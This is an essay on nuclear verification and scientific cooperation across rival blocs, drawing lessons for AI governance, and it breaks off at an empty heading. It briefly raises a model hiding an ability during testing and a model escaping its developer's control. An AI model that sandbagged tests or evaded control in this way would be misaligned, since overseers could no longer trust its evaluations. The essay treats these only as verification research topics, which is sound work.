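Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not notify other countries. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power plant in Sweden, where a worker had picked up contamination on his shoes outdoors. Swedish diplomats asked questions in Moscow, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a short announcement of the accident.

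Blix flew to Moscow on 5 May with Morris Rosen, the American who ran the agency's nuclear safety work, and Leonard Konstantinov, a Soviet deputy director general. Soviet officials took them over the wrecked reactor by helicopter less than two weeks after the accident. They probably would not have shown it to an American so soon if he had not worked for the agency.

In late August more than 500 experts gathered in Vienna to hear the Soviet explanation. Valery Legasov, the chemist who led the delegation, spoke for about five hours and handed over a report of nearly 400 pages. He described the test the crew had been running, the safety systems they had switched off, and the reactor's tendency to gain power as its cooling water boiled away. Western specialists had expected evasion, and many were impressed.

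The Soviet account was incomplete, though. It put most of the blame on the operators and left out a serious fault in the control rods, which could briefly raise the reactor's power as they went in. Soviet engineers had observed this at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The agency's safety advisers largely accepted the Soviet version in 1986, then revised their assessment in 1992 to put much more weight on the reactor's design. The Vienna meeting was therefore only a partial success at sharing facts. Moscow admitted a good deal that embarrassed it, but it chose what to admit, and the experts at the meeting could not check its account.

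Diplomats had meanwhile drafted two treaties in about four weeks. A special session of the General Conference adopted both on 26 September 1986, five months to the day after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when radioactive material escapes, or probably will, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then supply the rest as it becomes available:

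- the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the amount, composition and height of the release
- the weather and water conditions that others need to forecast its spread
- radiation measurements
- protective measures outside the site, whether under way or planned

Each state names a contact point that others can reach at any hour. States do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. The second treaty, on assistance, lets a state ask for foreign experts and equipment, and settles in advance who directs them and who pays.

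The drafters could work quickly because much of the text already existed. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, agency experts had written guidelines on emergency help and on reporting accidents across borders. Governments had not wanted to make them binding until Chernobyl. Mikhail Gorbachev, whose government had the most to hide, called for an early-warning system on television on 14 May. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that rules made after a crisis work best when they build on existing institutions and expertise. The guidelines are a good example of such expertise.

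The promise also required little of states, which agreed to tell each other about accidents, with no inspections or penalties. A treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves took until 1994, and it relies on members reviewing each other's reports. US-Soviet relations were bad the month of the session, as Moscow had arrested the American journalist Nicholas Daniloff on spying charges four weeks earlier. But they were improving that year, and Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan were already working towards another summit.

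The warning system has worked unevenly since. The agency's emergency centre now operates around the clock, and Japan used it after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In autumn 2017, however, European countries again learned of a release from their own monitoring stations, which picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied any accident and no state has reported one. The levels were low, so Russia could argue that it had nothing to report.

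### Inspectors on a front line

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Argentine head, led a team across the front line that September, and his staff have remained at the plant in rotation. By late August 2025 the agency had sent 217 missions to Ukraine's five nuclear sites, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025). The report also describes what the Zaporizhzhia team could and could not do that summer.

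| Open to the team | Closed to the team |
|---|---|
| Reactor halls, main control rooms and safety-system rooms | The western part of every turbine hall, where the team reported a military presence |
| The 750 kV switchyard | The 150/330 kV switchyard |
| Mechanical and electrical warehouses | The central warehouse, since 31 July 2024 |
| Many conversations with staff about staffing and equipment | Open conversation when security personnel intervened |
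| Tests of the emergency diesel generators | Details of any plan to connect the plant to Russia's grid |

The Board and the General Conference have repeatedly told Russia to leave the plant and return it to Ukraine. Russia has ignored them, but it stays on the Board and lets the inspectors in. Grossi deals with both sides. In June 2025 he met President Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv and, three days later, the head of the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom in Kaliningrad.

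This contact has led to local ceasefires for power line repairs at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. All six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps need electricity. The IAEA's *Update 335* describes a "window of silence" that the agency arranged in October 2025, during which technicians repaired power lines and ended the plant's longest blackout until then. The fifth such truce began on 27 February 2026, according to the IAEA's *Update 342*, and the seventh had started by 7 September, according to World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reports that the ninth took effect on 5 December, when the plant had been on diesel generators since 25 November. Very few other institutions have arranged even a brief local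 ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine.

The truces have not made the plant safe. It lost all outside power nine times between the invasion and July 2025, and nineteen more times by the end of November 2026. Even after each repair, it depends on one or two lines that the fighting may cut again. The agency is also cautious about assigning blame. After the November blackout it said the line had failed "reportedly" because of military activity, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026), but did not say whose. Its staff can establish technical facts that neither army would accept from the other, but they rarely say who fired, and they might well lose their access if they did.

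### Iran after the strikes

A state under inspection can stop cooperating if it comes to see the inspectors as a danger, as Iran did in 2025. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and sites. Nineteen members voted in favour, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the agency withdrew its inspectors.

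In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections, and by November inspectors had visited many of the sites that the strikes had spared, according to a statement by Grossi (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement dead the same day. In February 2026 Grossi advised on verification at two rounds of indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva, the second on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again, and verification in Iran stopped entirely. Since then inspectors have entered only the Bushehr power plant, in June and again in September.

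Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the agency last knew the size of its stockpile. That uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Under the agency's own guidelines, inspectors should verify such material every month. The Western members of the Board complained in November 2026 that inspectors had not verified it for a year and a half, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections because they cannot show what vehicles carry. In early 2026 the agency saw regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but could not tell what was being moved.

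The Board several times put off its strongest formal step, reporting Iran to the Security Council, before taking it. The United States, Britain, France and Germany introduced a resolution to do so only in September 2026, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Grossi told the Council in October that granting access was Iran's "legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran replied in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

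Iran had been limiting inspections since 2021, long before the bombing, so its complaint is partly an excuse. But a state that lets inspectors in reveals where its most valuable equipment is, and two of the governments that have pressed hardest for those inspections have bombed the sites. The safeguards system did give warning, since the agency reported Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, but that warning led to strikes that left the agency unable to give further warnings.

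### The call for an IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for efforts to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They proposed that an international authority inspect systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the idea the following month but noted that only member states could create such a body, which they have not done.

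Scholars have worked on the comparison between AI and nuclear technology more than governments have. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports the usual objections: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about the risks. She replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, since we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Her point is best tested on the features that made the IAEA possible.

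**A measurable material.** Nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and enrichment can be physically measured. The Bushehr reactor runs on fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, while weapons use about 90 percent. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which a few firms make and inspectors could count. But the same chips can forecast the weather or train a dangerous model, and the computing power needed to reach a given ability keeps falling, so any threshold would soon be out of date. The finished model is even harder to track, because copying it leaves the original in place, and the equation that reveals missing uranium would always come out at zero.

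The small number of sites to inspect is a feature that transfers better to AI, for now. The largest models need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can find them. As at Isfahan, though, satellite images do not show what is happening inside, and a trained model can run in many smaller places. Inspection would therefore have to happen during training, inside the companies' most secret facilities.

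Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise by the five nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) adapts this bargain to frontier AI. Member states would regulate it at home, share its benefits widely and together keep chips from nonmembers. Such an arrangement could fail the way the Baruch Plan did. The United States proposed that plan in 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it as a scheme to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, expect rivals to respond the same way to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

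**Great-power interest.** Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. The United States and China have reached no such understanding on AI. Wilkinson and colleagues think that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its industry, and that China cannot let outsiders examine confidential models and training. The superpowers never opened their weapons laboratories to the IAEA, whereas an AI agency would have to begin with the two leading powers. The United States and China could make a more modest deal, closer to the NPT, to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from everyone else. Even that would be difficult while Chinese companies publish strong models for anyone to download.

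Iran now cites threats of attack as its reason for refusing access to inspectors, a difficulty that most of these proposals were written too early to consider. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2025 that rivals could deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI facilities. Such threats may be incompatible with inspections, because a government that expected an attack on its data centres would be foolish to give foreign inspectors their layout.

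### Parts that might transfer

Some parts of the nuclear system don't depend on measuring material or having a right to enter sites. After the Chernobyl accident, the companies and state enterprises that run reactors founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in 1989. Its members, from both sides of the Cold War, send engineers to review each other's plants in confidence. AI companies could review each other's safety practices in a similar way, although they compete worldwide and nuclear plants seldom do. Information barriers might also let an inspector learn whether a model had passed a test without seeing the model. Jeffrey Ding studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with rivals and found that more complex help needs more trust.

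Incident notification has the best record of quick agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend writing treaty texts before an AI crisis happens, and building back-channels and networks of experts who can reach each other during one. The post-Chernobyl convention shows what such a text would have to settle. An AI treaty would need a trigger as clear as a radioactive release that may cross a border, for instance a model operating beyond its developer's control on computers in another country. It would also need a list of facts to report and an office staffed around the clock. Any US–China channel for AI incidents would have the same requirements. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that companies hold most of the data on AI failures, so companies would have to notify their governments first.

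A duty to report AI incidents would be harder to enforce than the nuclear one, because other countries can measure fallout. Chernobyl stayed secret for only two days because the wind carried fallout to Sweden. A government whose laboratory had lost control of a model might hope to keep the loss secret for much longer, and so would have less reason to notify other countries.

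## Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

Sweden learned of the Chernobyl accident from fallout carried there by the wind, but a nuclear bomb that explodes deep underground may release none. It does shake the rock, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can record the tremor. In the late 1950s, hopes for a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT), covering every kind of nuclear test, came to depend on whether anyone could tell such a tremor from an earthquake. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War later worked on this problem together in Geneva for twenty years, including years when their governments were not negotiating a ban.

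### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground moves outwards in some directions and inwards in others. The fastest tremor, called the P-wave, reaches distant stations first. In theory, its arrival lifts the ground at every station after an explosion, but lowers it at some stations after an earthquake. In 1958 this "first motion" was the only accepted way of telling the two apart. It proved unreliable, because background noise often hides the start of a weak signal.

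In the 1960s seismologists found a better method, which compares an event's surface waves with its P-waves. When their P-waves are the same size, earthquakes produce much larger surface waves than explosions do. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, cite measurements from Nevada in which the earthquakes' surface waves were on average more than six times larger. Many earthquakes do not need this comparison, because they start too deep or too far out at sea to be secret tests.

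The number of tremors that nobody could identify mattered politically because each might be a hidden test. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of such tremors, but the Soviet Union saw inspection as a cover for spying. The fewer tremors seismologists could identify, the more inspections a treaty would need.

### The Conference of Experts

On 1 July 1958 scientists from the United States, Britain, France, Canada, the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts. They had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier, which released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7 kilotons).

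The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 percent of events as small as one kiloton. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 percent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Estimates of the number of unidentified earthquakes, which would need inspection, ranged from 20 to 100 a year. In August both sides agreed to recommend a network based on his plan, but they did not agree on who would order inspections. The Western delegates wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, while the Soviet delegates wanted each inspection decided separately and subject to a veto.

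The agreement on the network lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada, called Hardtack II. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that earthquakes equivalent to a given explosion were ten to fifteen times more common than the experts had thought. The network would therefore identify events reliably only above about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter, an American physicist, then calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Soviet officials asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat.

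The new data were better than one test could provide, but some of the American conclusions were badly wrong. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur and underestimated how well a network could work. He had also used a poor formula for converting a tremor's magnitude (m) into an explosion's yield in kilotons (Y). Richards and Zavales compare it with later measurements:

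- Romney's formula: m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y
- Nevada, as reported in 1981: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, as reported in 1992: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 19 kilotons. By later formulas, that magnitude corresponds to about 10 kilotons at the American test site in Nevada and only 2.5 at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Neither government knew then that the limit would have restricted Soviet testing far more than American testing.

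By early 1963 President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Nikita Khrushchev was offering two or three. They settled that summer for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

Meanwhile American funding greatly expanded seismology. The US government had spent about $450 million on a seismology research programme by 1970, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by the NORSAR seismologists Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. NORSAR is a Norwegian research centre that began as a US-funded station for recording Soviet tests. By the late 1960s seismic methods met the standard that Washington had set in 1963, but no comprehensive ban followed.

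### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists continued to attend occasional meetings at the disarmament conference in Geneva. After one in July 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that such meetings would achieve little without a permanent group and a clear mandate, according to *The GSE Story* (2025) by Rodolfo Console, an Italian member of the group that resulted. Sweden formally proposed such a group in 1976, and on 22 July the conference set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts.

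The group's job was to design an international monitoring system, not to negotiate a ban. The system would combine a network of existing and planned stations, links to carry their data, and centres to analyse it. Experts from 27 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, both Germanys, India and Pakistan, came to at least one of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union missed the first session but joined soon afterwards, and a Chinese seismologist was attending by 1986.

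In 1977 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened separate talks on a comprehensive ban. The talks stopped in November 1980, and Ronald Reagan's government later decided not to resume them. The experts' group kept working and held nine sessions between February 1980 and March 1984, while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan and the Soviet Union walked out of missile talks in Geneva. The experts also met at informal receptions.

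The group kept working even when relations between the blocs were poor, but politics limited what it could do and how fast. The Soviet delegation wanted to move in small steps, and for many years its experts stayed away from technical workshops outside Geneva. The group's first worldwide trial therefore exchanged only basic readings, such as when a signal arrived and how strong it was. In July 1986, a year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, the Soviet ambassador proposed exchanging full recordings of the waves. Ringdal and colleagues describe this as a radical change in the group's atmosphere.

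| Trial | Participants | Data centres | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | 37 countries, 75 stations | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | The world weather service's network could carry basic readings, but equipment and standards needed work |
| April–June 1991 | 34 countries, 60 stations | The same three and Canberra | Full recordings gave better results, and one centre would work better than four |
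| January 1995 to early 2000 | 60 countries by the end, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Arlington only | One centre could run a daily worldwide service |

The second trial was useful largely because of its faults. The group's progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) recorded that the centres could not match more than half of the reported signals to any event. Only about 40 percent of the events in the final lists had been reported by all four centres. About half the stations were in or around Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, while Africa and South America had few stations. Moscow and Washington were endorsing a frank account of the faults in a system in which both had a stake, which comes close to meeting the test for shared facts.

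NORSAR had already developed a better way to match signals to events. Older software estimated where an event had happened and then searched for signals that fitted. The new method laid a grid over the map and checked whether the signals at the various stations fitted an event at each point and moment. The third trial used this method for the whole world.

### Seismometers near the test sites

The group worked through governments, but the first American instruments near the main Soviet test site arrived through a private agreement. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental organization, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near both countries' test sites. By July a team led by Californian seismologists was recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 km of the Semipalatinsk test site.

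The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous August, so at first there were no Soviet explosions to record. When it resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during tests. They could still use earthquakes and chemical explosions to study how well the local rock carried seismic waves. The agreement also showed that Moscow could accept foreign monitors on its territory, which Soviet negotiators had resisted for nearly thirty years.

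A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the two governments disputed whether Soviet tests exceeded that limit. Strong P-waves from the tests led some American officials to believe they did. But the old, stable rock under Kazakhstan absorbs much less of the waves' energy than the rock under Nevada. NORSAR's scientists estimated yields from a different type of wave, which travels through the Earth's crust, and got lower and more consistent results.

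In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's specialists measure a nuclear explosion at their test sites, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The American method estimated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. The two explosions were of similar size, yet a Norwegian station measured their P-waves at magnitudes 5.1 and 6.9. Each whole unit of magnitude means a tenfold larger wave, so an analyst who ignored the geology would have thought the Soviet bomb was far bigger.

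Ringdal and colleagues write that the controversy over yields then disappeared. They had a professional interest in that conclusion, and relations between Washington and Moscow were improving anyway. Even so, the accusation depended on a number that the two sides had now measured together. Both governments ratified the 1974 treaty in 1990.

### What the 1996 treaty took over

The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a comprehensive ban in January 1994. Its mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, told negotiators to take the expert group's work into account. The treaty's International Monitoring System consists of 337 facilities:

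- 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations
- 60 stations that listen for low-frequency sound in the air
- 11 stations that listen for sound in the oceans
- 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, some of which also detect radioactive gases
- 16 laboratories that analyse the samples

The list of primary seismic stations came largely from the third trial. The trial's single data centre became the model for the one in Vienna, which also received the trial centre's software. Countries had shared little of their experience with the other kinds of station, so the negotiators had less to build on for those.

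The treaty also kept the group's division between measurement and judgement. The Vienna centre analyses the data and sends the results to member states, but each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. An on-site inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council, a compromise between the automatic trigger that one side wanted in 1958 and the veto that the other wanted.

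The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996, by 158 votes to 3. It has not entered into force because 44 named states that had nuclear reactors must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's preparatory commission still describes its job as preparing the monitoring system for the treaty's entry into force (CTBTO, 2026).

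The system works even though the treaty is not in force. It detected the Indian and Pakistani tests in 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, and member states received the results quickly. Other data exchanges have been easier to stop. In 1992 NORSAR and a Russian institute set up a small array of seismometers at Apatity, in north-western Russia, which sent recordings to Norway by satellite. Russian regulations ended the transmissions in 2020.

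### Did politics set the date?

The history gives sceptics a good deal of support. Richards and Zavales judge that monitoring was good enough by the late 1960s, but the treaty came only after the Cold War had ended and the main nuclear powers had begun to stop testing. Political leaders also settled the treaty's hardest question. According to the Acronym Institute, President Bill Clinton committed the United States to a ban with no minimum yield in August 1995, which ended an argument among American agencies over how large a permitted test could be. A government that did not want a ban could even use the expert group to appear active, since taking part in a study of monitoring did not commit it to anything.

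But the experts' work affected what governments could do once they wanted a treaty. In 1958 the experts had data from one explosion, and new measurements upset their agreement within months. In 1994 they had a tested design that would soon be running during the negotiations, which took less than three years. The basic design dates from the group's first report in 1978, long before the governments adopted it, which is the order Peter Haas's theory predicts.

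The group also survived because its work was useful without a treaty, so governments were willing to fund it through years when a ban looked unlikely. The United States paid for much of the equipment because it wanted to measure Soviet tests anyway, and countries without nuclear weapons got better earthquake data.

### What an equivalent for AI would need

Seismologists could cooperate because earthquakes gave them plenty of non-secret data to practise on. A seismic recording also shows an explosion's approximate size and location without revealing the bomb's design. An equivalent group for AI would need a measurement problem with similar properties. Many current proposals for AI verification research involve access to chips or data centres, which immediately raises secrecy problems.

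One problem that Chinese and American researchers could study together is how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability during a test. Both can download the same openly published models. Each side could train copies to conceal some harmless skill, exchange them, and see whether the other side finds it. Neither would have to reveal its best model or its training methods. Tests for dangerous skills, such as making a pathogen, would be a worse place to start because the questions themselves may be sensitive.

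Such a group would have to study cheating openly. Soviet negotiators took Latter's work on cavities as a sign of bad faith, but research on cheating also showed the limits of evasion. NORSAR's scientists found that a test of less than a kiloton, one minute after a large earthquake, stood out clearly at higher frequencies. Governments would also do well not to base treaty limits on early estimates. A limit on the computing power used in training would soon be out of date and could repeat the mistake of the magnitude 4.75 threshold.

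An AI group would differ from the seismologists in two ways, however well it worked. It could not measure a model in a closed data centre from abroad, so it would need permission to run even a good test. The seismologists also had eighteen years between their first meeting and the start of treaty negotiations, but AI models change within months. An AI group would therefore have to run its first joint trial in its first year, on whatever models were then public, and expect to revise the method with each new generation.

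## Scientific academies and unofficial scientists' meetings

The American environmental group that put seismometers near the Soviet test site in 1986 made its agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. No government was formally a party, but the Academy belonged to the Soviet state, and no American would have reached Kazakhstan without the leadership's consent. In scientists' contacts between rival blocs, one side has often been much closer to its government than the other, which explains some of the contacts' successes and many of the doubts about them.

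### What an academy is

An academy of sciences is a society of distinguished researchers who elect new members, usually for life. Most academies award honours and advise governments, and some run laboratories. Congress chartered the US National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to answer the government's scientific questions, but the academy is a private body. Like the Royal Society in London, it elects its own president and can write to a foreign academy without asking permission.

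The Soviet Academy also elected its members, by secret ballot, but it reported to the Council of Ministers and ran several hundred institutes, some of which worked on weapons. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which the new communist government set up in 1949, has the rank of a ministry and runs about a hundred institutes. Russia's academy lost its institutes to a government agency in 2013, and the government now approves the candidates for academy president.

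An agreement with the Soviet or Chinese academy usually has the state's approval, while the American academy can commit only itself. American scientists have found it frustrating that their counterparts rarely speak only for themselves. It could also be useful, because a message given to a Soviet academician had a fair chance of reaching the Soviet government.

### Exchanges, a boycott and an exception

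The American and Soviet academies signed their first exchange agreement in 1959. It set quotas for visits, which both sides counted carefully. American hosts often complained that Moscow sent different people from the ones they had invited.

In January 1980, a month after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the Soviet government exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before becoming the country's best-known dissident, and he was a foreign associate of the American academy. The academy suspended joint seminars for six months, then kept extending the suspension. Individual visits could continue, though many American scientists refused to go. The two academies signed a new agreement in 1986, some months before Mikhail Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow. The boycott probably did little to free him, but it shows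 that a private academy can politicise its own contacts without government pressure.

The academy exempted nuclear weapons from its boycott. In 1980 it set up the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), whose members included physicists who had worked on American weapons. The committee began meeting a group from the Soviet Academy in 1981, usually twice a year, and continued after the official missile talks collapsed in late 1983. The Soviet participants included Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, both of whom later advised Gorbachev. CISAC issued no joint statements, but its members briefed officials in Washington. The meetings are good evidence that scientists can stay in contact when their governments are hostile. Their effect on policy is much harder to judge because they were private, which let participants speak openly but left few records.

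CISAC opened a similar dialogue with Chinese specialists in 1988. Twenty years later the two sides published a joint English–Chinese glossary of nuclear terms. Shared definitions are a modest result, but any later negotiators would need them.

### The institute in Laxenburg

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) went beyond exchanges by employing researchers from both blocs in one building. President Lyndon Johnson's government proposed it in 1966. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's former national security adviser, negotiated it with Dzhermen Gvishiani, a Soviet science official who was Premier Alexei Kosygin's son-in-law. Twelve academies and similar bodies signed its charter in October 1972, and Austria rented it a palace at Laxenburg, outside Vienna, for a token sum. Because the members were scientific organisations, East and West Germany could both join before they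 had settled how to recognise each other.

The researchers studied energy, water, population and pollution. In the 1980s they built a computer model called RAINS, which traced sulphur from each country's chimneys to the lakes and forests where it fell and was used to find the cheapest way to reduce the damage. European governments used RAINS to negotiate their 1994 treaty on sulphur emissions. This fits Peter Haas's account of experts laying the basis for agreements between governments, although the Cold War was over by then.

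The Reagan administration stopped paying the American share in 1982, amid budget cuts and suspicions that Soviet intelligence was using the institute. The National Academy of Sciences gave up its membership. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a separate learned society, replaced it as the American member, using private money, so American participation continued on a smaller budget. The Soviet Union had no private bodies that could have done the same if its government had withdrawn.

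### Pugwash and the anti-ballistic missile treaty

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and thinkers signed a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. It led to a meeting of 22 people from both blocs in July 1957 at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences have continued since, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who did most to run them. Chinese scientists attended at first, stayed away after 1960 as Beijing fell out with Moscow, and returned in 1985.

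Advocates of AI dialogues often cite Pugwash. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, for instance, credits it with influencing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, but gives no evidence. The political scientists Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), and Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), have looked for such evidence.

The idea was that defending cities against missiles makes everyone less safe. Extra warheads cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them, so a country facing a missile defence will build more missiles. In a crisis, a country with a defence might also strike first, hoping to shoot down any missiles the enemy could still launch. Adler traces this reasoning to a small group of American scientists and strategists at universities and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that served the Air Force, who took it into government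 under President Kennedy.

At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, Jack Ruina, who had recently directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the American physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defence. Their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced. Later that year Nikolai Talensky, a retired general who attended Pugwash, published an article supporting missile defence as purely protective. A smaller Soviet–American study group under Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, continued to discuss the subject.

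In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to Kosygin, who replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. A month later Sakharov, still a trusted weapons designer, wrote to the party leadership in favour of a joint moratorium on missile defences, but the leadership turned him down. Yet when official arms talks opened in November 1969, Soviet delegates readily agreed that missile defences could destabilise the balance, which surprised many of the Americans. The treaty of May 1972 limited each country to two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

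Evangelista draws on Soviet archives and interviews to argue that Soviet scientists passed on what they had learned from the Americans. The sequence fits, but other explanations fit it as well:

- McNamara could put the argument to Kosygin directly, without any help from Pugwash.
- The system around Moscow was expensive and worked poorly, so Soviet planners could have lost faith in missile defence on their own.
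- Washington announced its own system in September 1967, and the Senate kept it alive by a single vote in August 1969. Moscow may have wanted a treaty because it feared losing that race.

Many accounts of Pugwash's influence come from people who took part. The scientists probably gave the Soviet side the argument it eventually used, and may have shortened the talks. It is much less certain that they made the Soviet leaders want a treaty, since the American programme gave those leaders a reason to want one anyway.

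Evangelista argued in a 1995 article on the paradox of state strength that outsiders can easily get a hearing in an open system like the American one, but rival lobbies can soon undo what they achieve. The Soviet system shut out nearly everyone, but the few who reached the leader could change policy quickly. Velikhov's access to Gorbachev helped the American seismologists get into Kazakhstan. If the same holds for China, a few well-connected scientists there could matter more than a large number of American ones.

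### After the invasion of Ukraine

The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany's main research organisations, including its national academy, recommended freezing all cooperation with Russian state institutions. In March the federation of European academies suspended the Russian and Belarusian academies. France's national research centre stopped new projects with Russia. In June the White House told federal agencies to wind down work with Russian state institutes, but did not forbid private contacts between scientists. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, but kept an agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow.

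Russian membership of worldwide bodies survived better. The International Science Council, to which most national academies belong, kept the Russian academy and argued against isolating whole scientific communities. Pugwash also kept its Russian members. Western institutions generally cut joint projects more readily than committee seats. Similarly, the European states at WHO closed the Moscow office but let Russia keep its vote. Joint projects are more useful for talks on AI risk, because they produce shared facts, while a seat provides only contact.

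Public dissent also became dangerous for Russian scientists. Several thousand signed an open letter against the war in its first days, but in March 2022 parliament made spreading "false information" about the army punishable by up to fifteen years in prison. Visitors can no longer assume that a Russian colleague who says nothing about the war agrees with it.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

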